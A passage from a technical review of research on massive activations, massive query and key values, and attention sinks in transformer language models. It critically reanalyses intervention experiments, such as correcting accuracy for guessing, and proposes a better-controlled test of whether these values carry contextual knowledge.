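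In these heads, the queries or the keys are nearly the same at every token before rotation. On average, a single direction accounts for more than 90 percent of the squared length of one or the other. The differences in attention must therefore come mainly from the rotation. Cheng and colleagues attribute the constant direction in Qwen's first layer to large biases, fixed vectors that the model adds to every query and key. A large value that comes from a bias is the same for every word, so it can't by itself encode what a passage means.

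They also left six pairs at a time unrotated. The pattern weakened most when these were fast pairs, less when they were medium, and least when they were slow. This is consistent with the view that fast pairs handle position, but it provides little evidence about massive values, because leaving a pair unrotated doesn't change its length, and a slow pair hardly turns over a few tokens anyway.

Fast pairs also cause unwanted patterns because they repeatedly return to the same angle. Du, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *WavePrune*, found that a head in Qwen3 8B that attends mainly to the previous token also attends to many tokens farther back. The extra attention disappeared when they ignored each pair's contribution at distances beyond its first full turn. Without retraining, this raised the scores of four of five models on HELMET, a benchmark for long texts. Qwen3 8B's score rose from 35.7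 to 40.0.

This intervention doesn't change any pair slow enough to be an offset feature, because such a pair never completes a turn. For Qwen3 8B and a text of 32,768 tokens, those are the 24 slowest of 64 pairs. The model can thus use distant tokens when only its slower pairs contribute to their scores. This is expected if slow pairs carry meaning, but it is also compatible with offsets. The extra lines also show that any offsets in the intact model don't remove all the repeats.

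### Predictions for overwriting the values

Jin and colleagues argue that if the slowly rotating pairs of dimensions carry meaning, overwriting their largest entries should harm the model's use of the prompt more than its recall from the weights.

Offsets lead to a different prediction. In a head like the one in Gemma, writing the same number at every token, as Jin and colleagues did, would remove much of the difference between the start marker and the other tokens. Suppose the marker's scaled score is 6.9 higher than that of each of 20 ordinary tokens. Removing that difference would reduce the marker's share of the attention from 98 percent to 5 percent. The head, which normally adds little that depends on the ordinary tokens, would then write a mixture of them into the hidden state. This could happen with any prompt, including a short factual question, so the damage should be general.

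The part of an offset that depends on distance should matter only in longer texts, so it can't explain the failures at 128 tokens. A pair that turns 0.0003 radians per token turns only about 2 degrees over 128 tokens, so it can barely separate near tokens from distant ones. At longer distances, this part might help explain why short factual questions survived better than long contextual tasks.

The two accounts are compatible as long as they concern different pairs or different heads. A slow pair contributes steadily over the whole context, which helps with both matching meanings and keeping the scores of ordinary tokens low. A single pair can even do some of both if it has a constant part that acts as an offset and varies slightly around it depending on the word.

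Jin and colleagues' intervention removes both the offset and the variation between tokens. An experiment could remove only the variation by replacing each massive dimension at ordinary tokens with its average over those tokens, while leaving the start marker and other sinks unchanged. If the model still found the passkey, that would show it relies on the offset, whereas failure would show that the information is in how the large values vary from token to token.

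## Massive activations in the hidden state and attention sinks

In models such as Llama 2, a few entries of the first token's hidden state are already thousands of times larger than the rest before any head computes the token's key. Unlike massive query and key values, these massive activations appear at only one or a few tokens.

In 2024, Mingjie Sun and colleagues measured the size and location of massive activations in several language models. In Llama 2 7B, the hidden states of a short sentence have about 40,000 entries at each layer, and at most four are massive. The largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. The massive activations are always in the same two channels, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In Llama 2 13B they occur only at the first token, and in Mixtral 8x7B they also occur at words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

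### Zeros and averages

To find out what these entries do, the researchers overwrote them in the layer where they first appear. When they set the entries to zero, Llama 2 7B's perplexity became too large for the computer to represent, and its average accuracy on five sets of questions fell from 69 to 37 percent, below the score of about 40 expected from guessing. When they instead set each entry to its average over 100 texts, perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 5.47 and accuracy changed by 0.01 points. Zeroing the same number of ordinary entries did no harm.

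So the model needs these entries to be large, but it doesn't use the way they vary from text to text. They act like a constant bias, and a constant can't tell the model whether a passage names London or Paris as the capital. (Jin and colleagues replaced massive values with an overall average, which didn't preserve the size of the entry it replaced.)

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on a wider range of models. The table gives each model's perplexity on Wikipedia text.

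| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon 2 11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Setting the massive activations to zero ruined only the Llama and Mistral models, and replacing them with their averages harmed none of the models. OLMo 2 7B had no massive activations. Owen and colleagues found no clear sign of which models depend on them.

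When a model depends on massive activations, attention seems to be the reason. From the layer after they appear, Llama 2 7B directs most of its attention to the tokens that carry them, which makes these tokens attention sinks. The sinks' value vectors then add nearly the same vector at every later position. Mingjie Sun and colleagues suspected that the model builds this constant vector because attention has no bias term. They trained a GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value in each attention head, and it performed as well as the ordinary model without developing massive activations. Owen and colleagues report that this remedy doesn't work in every model.

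### How the first token becomes a constant

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Shangwen Sun and colleagues traced how the entries arise and disappear. In their numbering, layer 2 consists of blocks 3 and 4.

| Model | Number of blocks | Block that adds the entries | Blocks that cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 (layer 2) | 62 (layer 31) |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 (layer 7) | 70 and 72 (layers 35 and 36) |

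All of these are feed-forward blocks. The early one amplifies a single direction, $s$, in its normalized input $x$. For certain neurons here, the gate and up rows point in nearly the same direction, and SiLU leaves the first token's gate terms almost unchanged. The gate and up terms are then both nearly proportional to $s\cdot x$, so their product, the neuron's coefficient, grows with its square. The block's output in a massive channel $k$ is approximately

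$$\lambda_k\,(s\cdot x)^2$$

where $s$ has length 1 and $\lambda_k$ is a large number that depends only on the weights.

With 4,096 channels, $x$ has length 64. Its dot product with $s$ is typically about 1 if $x$ points in a random direction, and 32 if $x$ is at 60 degrees to $s$. With $\lambda_k=2.5$, the block writes about 2.5 in the first case and 2,560 in the second. Because $s$ is almost the same for all the massive channels, they become large together and in fixed proportions.

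The blocks that follow add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to these channels, so the entries stay almost unchanged in the residual sum through the middle layers. Near the end, one or two blocks cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

In between, every attention block receives the token only after normalization. The two largest entries in Llama 2 7B average 2,557 and −1,507. Ignoring the learned scales, normalization turns them into about 55 and −32, and it shrinks an ordinary entry of 0.2 to 0.004. In a token whose entries all had a magnitude of about 0.2, the same entry would become 1. The ordinary entries distinguish one first word from another, so normalization removes almost all of the difference between first words.

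A head therefore computes nearly the same key for this token in every text, and training can align the head's queries with that key. Where this happens, the token becomes a sink. In other heads, the queries are closer to the keys of ordinary tokens. (A slow rotary pair can supply much of the gap in scores, as in the Gemma 7B head described earlier.)

The first token can attend only to itself, so each head outputs that token's own value vector. The whole attention block therefore applies one fixed matrix to the token, and training can make that matrix steer almost any token towards $s$. When Shangwen Sun and colleagues placed each token in the vocabulary first in the sequence, more than 98 percent developed massive activations in each of seven models. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, which has a similar effect.

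### Suppressing one without the other

The same researchers tested whether massive activations and attention sinks can each occur without the other by training 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch, changing one part of the design or training each time. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave, on average, more than 30 percent of its attention to some token in the first half of a 64-token text.

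| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46% | 3,818 |
| Additional normalization after each block | 9.8 | 45% | 520 |
| The same, with normalized queries and keys in place of the attention block's normalized input | 10.0 | 42% | 92 |
| A bounded function of each entry in place of normalization | 10.0 | 61% | 153 |
| A gate on each head that depends on the hidden state | 10.1 | 6% | 186 |
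| Training only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13% | 38,470 |

The changes to normalization removed most of the massive activations but left the sinks in place. Training only on later positions made sinks rare, while the largest activation grew tenfold. So large activations are neither necessary nor sufficient for sinks. Perplexity hardly changed in any row, though a loss in some narrower ability might not show up in it.

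The last two rows also suggest that sinks serve as a substitute for a gate, which lets a head reduce its output when that output wouldn't be useful. Without a gate, the head's attention weights still have to add up to one, and a sink can take the unneeded weight harmlessly. Shangwen Sun and colleagues think this mainly helps heads that deal with nearby words ignore distant ones, which would explain why sinks become rare when training leaves out short contexts.

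Attention sinks and massive activations can form without feed-forward blocks. In a model with attention blocks in place of all its feed-forward blocks, 74 percent of heads still had a sink, and the largest activation was 637. Such a model builds up large activations gradually over many layers, whereas a feed-forward block can produce them in one step.

### One layer, one direction or one channel

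Other work from 2026 gives somewhat different accounts of that step. Shi and colleagues trace massive activations to a single layer in each model, such as layer 7 in Qwen3 4B. They find that the learned scales of the normalization before the feed-forward block favour the first token, and that the block then amplifies it much further. Shangwen Sun and colleagues fold these scales into the next weight matrix, so the two papers largely describe the same computation. However, Shangwen Sun and colleagues find that two blocks in different layers, rather than one, add the massive activations in Qwen 2.5 7B.

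*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) narrows the trigger to one channel of the feed-forward block's input. In an example from Llama 3.2 1B, this channel is 8.8 at the first token, and no other channel reaches 2. Mao, Chen and colleagues also fed the block random vectors, and massive activations appeared when they moved a vector's largest entry into this channel, but not when they moved it into either of two other channels.

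They also dispute the earlier derivation's assumption that SiLU leaves the gate terms unchanged. Of the six models they examined, only Llama 2 7B came close to meeting this condition. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the gate terms before and after SiLU had a cosine similarity of only 0.23. But their formula also grows with the square of the input, and by their calculation from the weights, one neuron dominates the output in Llama 3.2 1B. The earlier quadratic formula requires SiLU to preserve the gate terms only for such dominant neurons, so a poor match over all the neurons doesn't refute it.

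The channel affects the attention sink less than it affects the massive activations. Mao and colleagues overwrote the channel's value at the first token and measured how much attention that token received in the next layer. The share stayed near 89 percent for every value from −2.5 upwards, a range that includes the values of ordinary tokens. It dropped only when they made the value strongly negative, and it was still about 46 percent with the massive activations gone.

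### The causal mask and the start marker

In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a token becomes a sink because it can attend only to itself. They used 64-token texts without a start marker. In one experiment, they rotated the first token's key as if the token were at a random later position. In another, they forced the 16th token to attend only to itself in every layer. The table gives the share of heads in which the token received more than 30 percent of the attention on average.

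| Model | Token 1, normal | Token 1, key rotated for a later position | Token 16, normal | Token 16, attending only to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93% | 93% | 1% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92% | 91% | 0% | 74% |
| Qwen2 7B | 82% | 79% | 0% | 51% |
| Pythia 1B | 73% | 75% | 0% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 3% | 15% | 4% | 15% |

Forcing an ordinary token to attend only to itself turned it into a strong sink in every model except Mistral, where the effect was weak. It also produced massive activations. Kiya and colleagues argue that the lack of mixing is decisive, since the token's attention output contains only its own value vector. They tested this with texts that repeat one token, so that attention can spread over many positions but every value vector is the same. In Llama 3.2 3B, all positions developed massive activations, and when they inserted a different token, the activations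 subsided at later positions. The effect was consistent in three of the five models.

This is good evidence for the causal mask, but the title's claim about RoPE goes further than the experiment supports. The slow rotary pairs, where most of the massive query and key values lie, rotate very little over such short texts, so giving the key a later position barely changes their contribution. Kiya and colleagues say they can't rule out some contribution from RoPE. Sinks don't require RoPE, though, because GPT-2 has them without it. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) describes a circuit that produces sinks in GPT-2 and notes that other models have sinks despite lacking one or another of the circuit's components. It concludes that no single mechanism explains sinks in all models.

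Studies disagree more sharply about whether the sink depends on the start marker or on the first position. According to *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026), it depends on the token, not the position. When the start marker moved to the ninth position, the sink moved with it, and replacing the marker with a random uncommon token removed the sink. Kiya and colleagues made a similar swap and found that both matter. With the marker in 16th position, Llama 2 7B had a sink there in 76 percent of heads and one at the first position in 92 percent. In Mistral, only 17 percent of heads kept a sink at the first position, so some models rely on the marker much more than others. The choice of an uncommon token may also explain part of the disagreement. In Shangwen Sun and colleagues' test, the few tokens that didn't develop massive activations in first position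 were mainly rare characters, which training had barely changed.

### Useful constant or handicap

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes that massive activations and attention sinks jointly keep attention from mixing tokens too much. A head that gives 90 percent of its attention to a sink has only 10 percent left for mixing ordinary tokens, but it would then copy the sink's content into every position. According to the paper, massive activations prevent this copying. An intervention supports this explanation. With massive activations fully suppressed, removing the sink token's value vector brought the sinks back. Without a value vector, the token adds nothing to other positions, so it can receive unwanted attention without affecting them even if its hidden state is ordinary.

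Kiya and colleagues say that a lack of mixing causes massive activations, while according to the token-mixing paper, massive activations prevent mixing. Both can be true, since the first claim is about how massive activations arise in a given text and the second is about why training might favour them.

Shi and colleagues, by contrast, argue that sinks are a handicap because a token whose vector is the same in every text makes attention patterns less responsive to the text. They masked some of the channels that have large normalization scales at the input to attention, which weakened the sinks without removing them. In a fine-tuned Qwen3 4B, scores on five benchmarks rose by 0.1 to 0.9 points. Gains this small are weak evidence that sinks are a handicap, and they are consistent with the view that a model needs some of the sink's effect.

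### Consequences for facts

The neurons that produce massive activations have the same form as those said to store facts. The dominant neuron in Llama 3.2 1B has a key that responds to one channel and a value vector with a few enormous entries. Mathematically, this is a key–value pair like any other, but instead of a fact about the world, it stores a constant that attention uses.

Knocking out an early feed-forward block at every token may also remove the constant massive activations, which would make a model like Llama 2 fail at almost everything. Restricting the knockout to the last subject token usually avoids this problem, but it may not when the model has no start marker and the prompt opens with a one-token name, because the subject is then also the first token.

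Most of these studies provide little evidence about contextual knowledge. Shangwen Sun and colleagues report only perplexity besides their measures of sinks and activations, and Kiya and colleagues report no accuracy figures. Mingjie Sun and colleagues use five question sets, one of which supplies a passage with each question, but they report only the average over all five.

*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the exception. Hybrid models replace many full-attention layers with layers that need less computation because they compress the earlier text into a fixed-size summary. In these models, massive activations rise just before each remaining full-attention layer and largely fade in between, unless the full-attention layers are close together.

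Su and colleagues zeroed the first token's four largest entries at the input to every full-attention layer in six hybrid models with 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy. The last column shows how much of the accuracy above chance remained, assuming chance is 50% on PIQA, 25% on ARC-Easy and 0% on the other tests.

| Test | Intact | Entries zeroed | Kept above guessing |
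|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 70.1% | 66.8% | 83% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 65.6% | 56.4% | 77% |
| SQuAD (answers in a passage) | 37.8% | 32.0% | 85% |
| Natural Questions (answers in a document) | 22.4% | 14.1% | 63% |
| SWDE (details from web pages) | 35.6% | 16.1% | 45% |
| FDA (details from documents) | 45.4% | 15.3% | 34% |
| Hidden item in a long text, first version | 71.0% | 19.3% | 27% |
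| Hidden item in a long text, third version | 36.9% | 4.3% | 12% |

Retrieval from the prompt declined most, except on SQuAD. This resembles the pattern Jin and colleagues found for massive values. If the removed activations are as constant in these hybrids as in Llama 2, they can't contain information from the passage, so the larger loss on contextual tests doesn't show that they encode the context. The intervention also did general damage, raising perplexity from 11.6 to 20.1.

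Su and colleagues made a gentler edit, keeping the massive activations large between the full-attention layers instead of letting them fade. Average accuracy on SQuAD, Natural Questions, SWDE and FDA rose from 35.3 to 37.1 percent, while accuracy on ARC-Easy stayed almost the same, at 65.4 percent. This is better evidence of a link specific to context, because general damage to the model can't explain an improvement. The gain is small, however, and most of it came from SQuAD and SWDE.

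## Whether disrupting massive values harms contextual knowledge in particular

When Jin and colleagues overwrote the largest query and key entries, average accuracy fell below 10 percent on the contextual tests but only to about 75 percent on the parametric ones. This gap is their main evidence that massive values serve contextual knowledge. But the parametric questions have only two possible answers, so guessing gets about half of them right, and 75 percent is halfway between chance and a perfect score. Guessing a six-digit passkey in a contextual test almost never works, so accuracy there can fall close to zero.

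### Parametric accuracy without the guesses

Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, getting half of those right. Its accuracy is then

$$a=k+\frac{1-k}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=2a-1$$

Intact Llama 3 8B scored 95 percent on Sports, or 90 percent after correcting for the 50 percent expected from guessing. After the intervention it scored 74.5 percent, or 49 percent corrected. It therefore kept 54 percent of its corrected accuracy, compared with 78 percent of its raw accuracy. The table gives the corrected accuracy for all three models, using a chance level of 50 percent for the parametric tests and zero for arithmetic and passkeys.

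| Share of above-chance accuracy kept | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 53% | 77% | 66% |
| Sports | 57% | 54% | 53% |
| Art | 53% | 32% | 42% |
| Technology | 71% | 59% | 53% |
| Celebrity | 75% | 51% | 48% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19% | 5% | 19% |
| Passkey, 128 tokens | 2% | 9% | 9% |
| Passkey, 256 tokens | 0% | 0% | 1% |

On average, the models kept only 53 to 62 percent of their parametric accuracy, so it's hard to call the effect on stored facts "limited", though the contextual losses are still clearly larger. Individual figures are rough because four of the parametric tests have only 200 questions each. For Llama on Art, the share of accuracy kept could be anywhere from about 17 to 47 percent, given sampling error alone.

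The correction assumes that "yes" and "no" are equally often the right answer. This is true for Cities, because the dataset's source, *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), pairs one true statement with one false statement for each city. Jin and colleagues don't report the balance for the other four topics, but the 12 example questions they print are split evenly between "yes" and "no" answers. If 60 percent of the Sports answers were "yes", a model that always answered "yes" would score 60 percent, and Llama's share would drop from 54 to 41 percent. The correction could also understate the knowledge a disrupted model retained, if the model sometimes gave no usable answer and its guesses therefore scored below 50 percent.

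### Scores below guessing

The disrupted models probably often gave unusable answers on the film reviews. They were right in 2 to 11 percent of cases, while a model that couldn't understand a review but still replied "positive" or "negative" would be right about half the time.

The replies that Jin and colleagues print include a question from Gemma about what kind of movie the user was imagining, and a reply from Llama that was little more than a garbled version of its instructions. Qwen's reply was an offer to continue a story in which a character called Lena discusses Ingmar Bergman's films in Stockholm. Lena, Stockholm and Bergman all appear in a review that the researchers give as an example of the test, so Qwen had apparently processed part of the review, but its reply didn't include a judgment of it.

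Ignoring the instruction to judge the review could also count as a contextual failure, since the instruction is part of the context. But the disrupted models still followed a similar instruction in the Cities prompts, to judge whether a statement is true or false, often enough to score 76 to 88 percent.

Other tests also produced scores below the guessing rate. AQUA-RAT has five options per question, so guessing gets 20 percent, and disrupted Llama got 10. In the test that asks for the relation between A and C, guessing among three options gets 33 percent, and disrupted Qwen got 3. This test is the closest to a fair comparison because its prompts are about as short as the parametric ones, but a score of 3 percent again suggests that the model failed to answer more often than it answered wrongly.

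Jin and colleagues also measured perplexity and diversity. Diversity is the number of different two-word sequences in the output divided by the total number. For example, "the film the film the film" contains five such sequences but only two different ones, so its diversity is 0.4.

| Model and test | Perplexity, intact | Perplexity, disrupted | Diversity, intact | Diversity, disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
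| Llama 3 8B, film reviews | 8.4 | 112.6 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 4.2 | 8.4 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 2 9B, film reviews | 14.4 | 48.1 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GSM8K | 6.1 | 16.8 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, film reviews | 8.5 | 14.7 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 2.0 | 8.6 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

They take these results as further evidence that massive values support contextual knowledge. However, they report neither measure for the parametric tests, so the results can't show that the damage is selective. They also leave unclear which text the perplexity refers to, because their formula uses the input but they print the figures next to the models' replies. General damage could explain higher perplexity on either text, since it could make the models worse at predicting ordinary prose like the reviews or make their replies strange.

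Africa found a much larger effect in Llama 2 7B by zeroing every massive query and key dimension, about 1 percent of the total. Perplexity on short texts rose from 1.3 to 1,508. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions left it at 1.3. The damage was about the same for literary, technical and repetitive texts. A model with a perplexity of 1,508 can no longer predict text, so its failure to find a passkey is weak evidence about contextual knowledge in particular.

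### The length of the prompt and the answer

A Cities prompt has fewer than 20 words and needs a one-word answer. A passkey prompt has up to 1,024 tokens, a film review often has hundreds of words, and a GSM8K problem takes two to eight calculation steps. A small loss of reliability can ruin a long answer but barely affect a short one.

Jin and colleagues report that disrupted Llama scores 9 percent on six-digit passkeys and 0 percent on 12-digit ones, counting only perfect answers. A model that got each digit right 67 percent of the time, independently of the others, would score about the same: $0.67^6$, or 9 percent, on six digits and less than 1 percent on 12. This doesn't prove that Llama still read most of the digits, and the researchers say that a disrupted model may give no response at all. But scoring each digit separately would distinguish a model that misses one digit in three from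 one that can't retrieve any of the passkey, which counting only perfect answers can't do.

The parametric questions also require some contextual knowledge. To reject the statement that Lodz is in the Dominican Republic, a model has to compare the country stored in its parameters with the one in the prompt. The disrupted models could still do this for most cities, which suggests they could use information from a short context.

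### What the control leaves open

As a control, Jin and colleagues overwrote the smallest entries in each head. This matches the intervention in the number of entries but not in the size of the change. In the earlier made-up head, one dimension has a norm of 20 and the other 127 have a norm of 1. Setting the large one to zero removes 76 percent of the head's squared length, while setting 20 small ones to zero removes 4 percent. The control therefore shows that large entries matter more than small ones, but not whether an equally large disturbance elsewhere in the queries and keys would have the same effect.

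The description of the control is also ambiguous. If "smallest" means closest to zero, the control changed almost nothing. If it means the lowest signed value, as the formula suggests, the control overwrote the most negative entries, some of which may have been very large in magnitude.

The replacement value causes another problem, because writing the same average everywhere removes any constant offset along with the differences between tokens. The head in Gemma 7B that attends to the start marker shows what this can do. Its ordinary queries are close to (−4.1, 11.3) in one slow pair, its ordinary keys are close to (11.2, −3.5), and the start marker's key is (−2.5, 1.3). If we overwrite 11.3 and 11.2 with zero and ignore rotation, the scaled scores are

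$$\frac{(-4.1)(0)+(0)(-3.5)}{16}=0,\qquad \frac{(-4.1)(-2.5)+(0)(1.3)}{16}\approx 0.64$$

for an ordinary token and for the marker. In the intact head, the marker gets about 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. Now it gets about twice the weight. But this pair is nearly the same at every ordinary token, so overwriting it removed almost no information about the text.

If we instead replaced each of the two entries with its average over ordinary tokens, the head would work almost as before. When Mingjie Sun and colleagues did this with massive activations in the hidden state, the models' performance did not drop. No one seems to have tried it with massive values in queries and keys.

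*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) provides some indirect support for the offset explanation. It reports that training concentrates the energy of queries and keys in slow-turning pairs and that this distribution stays stable from prompt to prompt. The constant offsets Jonasson describes would produce this pattern. But a pair could also have a stable average length while its direction changes with each word, and then it would carry information.

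### Llama 2 without rotary position encoding

If massive values are a product of RoPE, does a model without RoPE still need them to use its context? Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) introduced a method that makes it possible to test this, called DroPE, in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*. DroPE removes the rotation from every layer of a model trained with RoPE, then continues training at the original context length. The model can still work out the order of tokens from the causal mask.

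For Llama 2 7B, the additional training took 20 billion tokens, a small fraction of the original training. The retrained model did better than the original on three long-document tests, averaging 26.1 compared with 20.0. The best method that kept RoPE and rescaled its rotation speeds averaged 21.9. Removing RoPE therefore doesn't prevent a model from using its context.

Africa compared the two versions of Llama 2 7B. In the retrained model, the number of massive dimensions fell from about 1,480 to 900 in the queries and from 1,500 to 1,330 in the keys. So massive values can persist in a model that no longer uses RoPE. Africa then replaced the top dimension in each head with the mean.

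| Test | Questions | With RoPE, intact | With RoPE, disrupted | Without RoPE, intact | Without RoPE, disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey | 20 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Film reviews | 100 | 44% | 5% | 30% | 15% |
| Cities | 200 | 89.5% | 57.5% | 79% | 88.5% |
| Sports | 100 | 60% | 52% | 73% | 67% |

With RoPE, the raw scores seem to confirm selective damage, and Africa interprets them this way. However, when corrected for guessing, the scores show that the model kept only 19 percent of its above-chance accuracy on Cities, with a plausible range of about 2 to 36 percent. It therefore lost most of its measurable knowledge of cities, as well as the passkey.

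Without RoPE, the same intervention left the passkey score unchanged at 12 correct answers out of 20. With so few trials, a moderate loss could have gone unnoticed, but a collapse like the one in the original model would have been visible. This is good evidence that a model can find a passkey without relying on the top dimension in each head.

Africa goes further and concludes that retrieval in the retrained model is entirely independent of massive values, which may be leftovers from the original training. But the passkey test changed only one dimension per head. When Africa zeroed all the massive dimensions, the retrained model's perplexity rose from 1.5 to 22.7, while zeroing random dimensions had no effect. So the retrained model still uses the massive dimensions, though it depends on them much less than the original does. Even with no dimensions disrupted, the retrained model was worse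 than the original at finding passkeys and scored below chance on film reviews. And since the retraining could change every weight, we can't tell from this comparison what massive values do in an ordinary model with RoPE.

### The best case for selective damage

Jin and colleagues' claim has support beyond the raw accuracy table. After correction for guessing, their three disrupted models kept at least 32 percent of their accuracy on every parametric test, but at most 9 percent on any passkey test. The disrupted models could also write fluent English. Gemma's reply about making a movie is friendly and grammatical but ignores the task, as one would expect if the disruption had impaired its use of the prompt but not its ability to write.

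The conflict test, in which the disrupted models did better than the intact ones, is harder to explain as general damage. The intact models got about half of the questions right, which Jin and colleagues describe as guessing, but these models may have been following the false statements in the prompt. A model that follows every such statement would answer "no" whenever asked whether a city is still in a given country. If true and false locations are equally common, it would get exactly half of the answers right. A model that answers from memory instead would do better.

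The prompt in this test is also only about two sentences long, so the damage can't come only from long distances or long answers. The test therefore supports the view that the intervention harms the use of stated facts more than recall.

The result doesn't show that massive values are special in this respect. A fact given in the context can reach the answer only through attention, so any strong disturbance of queries and keys could make a model rely more on what it learned in training, whichever dimensions are disturbed. The control that disrupts the smallest entries can't rule this out because it barely changes the attention scores.

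### Later tests of slow dimensions

Two related studies intervene on the slow-turning dimensions, where most massive values lie. Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, gave three models questions with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They masked some of the 128 query dimensions in the heads that attend most to the documents. The test has 2,655 questions with open-ended answers, so it avoids both the high guessing rate and the small samples. The table gives accuracy when the answer is in the first document, farthest from the question, and when it is in the last, nearest to the question.

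| Model | First document, intact | Slowest 16 masked | Slowest 32 masked | Last document, intact | Slowest 16 masked | Slowest 32 masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 14% | 4% | 49% | 52% | 36% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59% | 42% | 30% | 57% | 56% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60% | 20% | 0% | 59% | 20% | 1% |

Masking the 32 fastest dimensions lowered average accuracy by at most about 2 points. When the 16 slowest were masked, Llama lost most of its accuracy if the answer was far away and none if it was near. The questions and the form of the answers were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the answer's position. For Llama and OLMo, this suggests that the slow dimensions matter more for reaching distant tokens than for contextual knowledge in general.

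Qwen lost as much accuracy when the answer was nearby. With 32 dimensions masked, it answered almost no questions correctly, although a 7-billion-parameter model would probably know some of the answers without the documents. That looks like general damage, but the prompt told the model to use only the documents, which may have discouraged it from answering from memory. Chiang and Yogatama didn't ask the same questions without the documents, so they can't compare the effect on contextual knowledge with the effect on knowledge stored in the model.

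*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) added better controls. The models had to find a random five-character passphrase in up to 4,096 tokens of text from old books. In OLMo 2 7B, Bayram zeroed dimensions in the 30 heads that most consistently attended to the passphrase.

| Dimensions zeroed per head | Accuracy, slowest dimensions | Accuracy, random dimensions |
|---|---|---|
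| 8 | 98.5% | 100% |
| 16 | 88.5% | 100% |
| 32 | 17.5% | 98% |
| 48 | 11.5% | 87% |
| 64 | 7% | 37.5% |

Zeroing the 16 slowest dimensions in other heads of the same layers had no effect. Zeroing them in the 30 retrieval heads raised perplexity on plain text by only 0.9 percent. This is the clearest case of zeroing slow dimensions damaging retrieval while leaving general prediction almost intact, though the damage was mild, as the model still found the passphrase 88.5 percent of the time. Bayram doesn't report perplexity for zeroing 32 dimensions, which made retrieval collapse. In Qwen 2.5 7B, zeroing 16 dimensions reduced accuracy to 31 percent and raised perplexity by 10 percent, so the damage was less selective.

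Bayram also zeroed the 16 dimensions with the largest query weights in each of these OLMo heads, and retrieval stayed at 100 percent. Bayram concludes that a dimension's speed matters and its size doesn't. The experiment supports this for the size of the weights, but it didn't test massive values as Jin and colleagues define them, so it doesn't necessarily contradict their findings. Large weights don't guarantee large values, because a query also depends on the hidden state that the weights multiply. The random control matches the number of dimensions but not the size of the change, and the experiment again included no questions about stored facts.

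### An experiment that could settle the question

A fair comparison would test both kinds of knowledge in the same way. In one version, a passage states the capital of an invented country, and the model has to name it. In the other, a passage of the same length is about something unrelated, and the model has to name the capital of a real country. Both questions would be open-ended, with one-word answers of similar length. The experimenter would keep only questions that the intact model answers correctly, and would choose pairs in which the right answer outscores the next best one by a similar margin. Otherwise, one kind of answer might be easier to disturb. Repeating the test with passages of 20, 200 and 1,000 tokens would separate the effect of distance from that of contextual knowledge.

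The control should shift each query and key by the same distance as the main intervention, but in a random direction among the ordinary dimensions. Let $C$ and $P$ be the accuracy on contextual and parametric questions. The selective effect of massive values is then

$$(C_{\text{control}}-C_{\text{massive}})-(P_{\text{control}}-P_{\text{massive}})$$

Suppose overwriting massive values leaves 20 percent accuracy on contextual questions and 60 percent on parametric ones, while the control leaves 30 and 65 percent. The gap is 40 points with massive values overwritten and 35 points in the control, so the selective effect is only 5 points, and most of the gap comes from disturbing attention at all. Without the control, the 40-point gap would look like strong evidence of selective damage.

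The experimenter would also compare two replacement values, the overall mean used in the original study and each dimension's own average over ordinary tokens. The second replacement would be made before rotation and would leave the start marker and other attention sinks unchanged.

| Replacement | If the values carry information from the context | If they mainly provide a constant offset |
|---|---|---|
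| Overall mean | Contextual answers fail more often | Both kinds of answer fail |
| Each dimension's own average | Contextual answers fail more often | Both kinds of answer survive |

Each run should also record perplexity on plain text and the share of replies that are usable answers, so that a model that has stopped answering isn't counted as having lost a fact. Chiang and Yogatama varied the distance to the answer, and Bayram used random dimensions, matched heads and plain text as controls. No published study appears to have combined such controls with questions about stored facts, or to have replaced massive values with their own averages.
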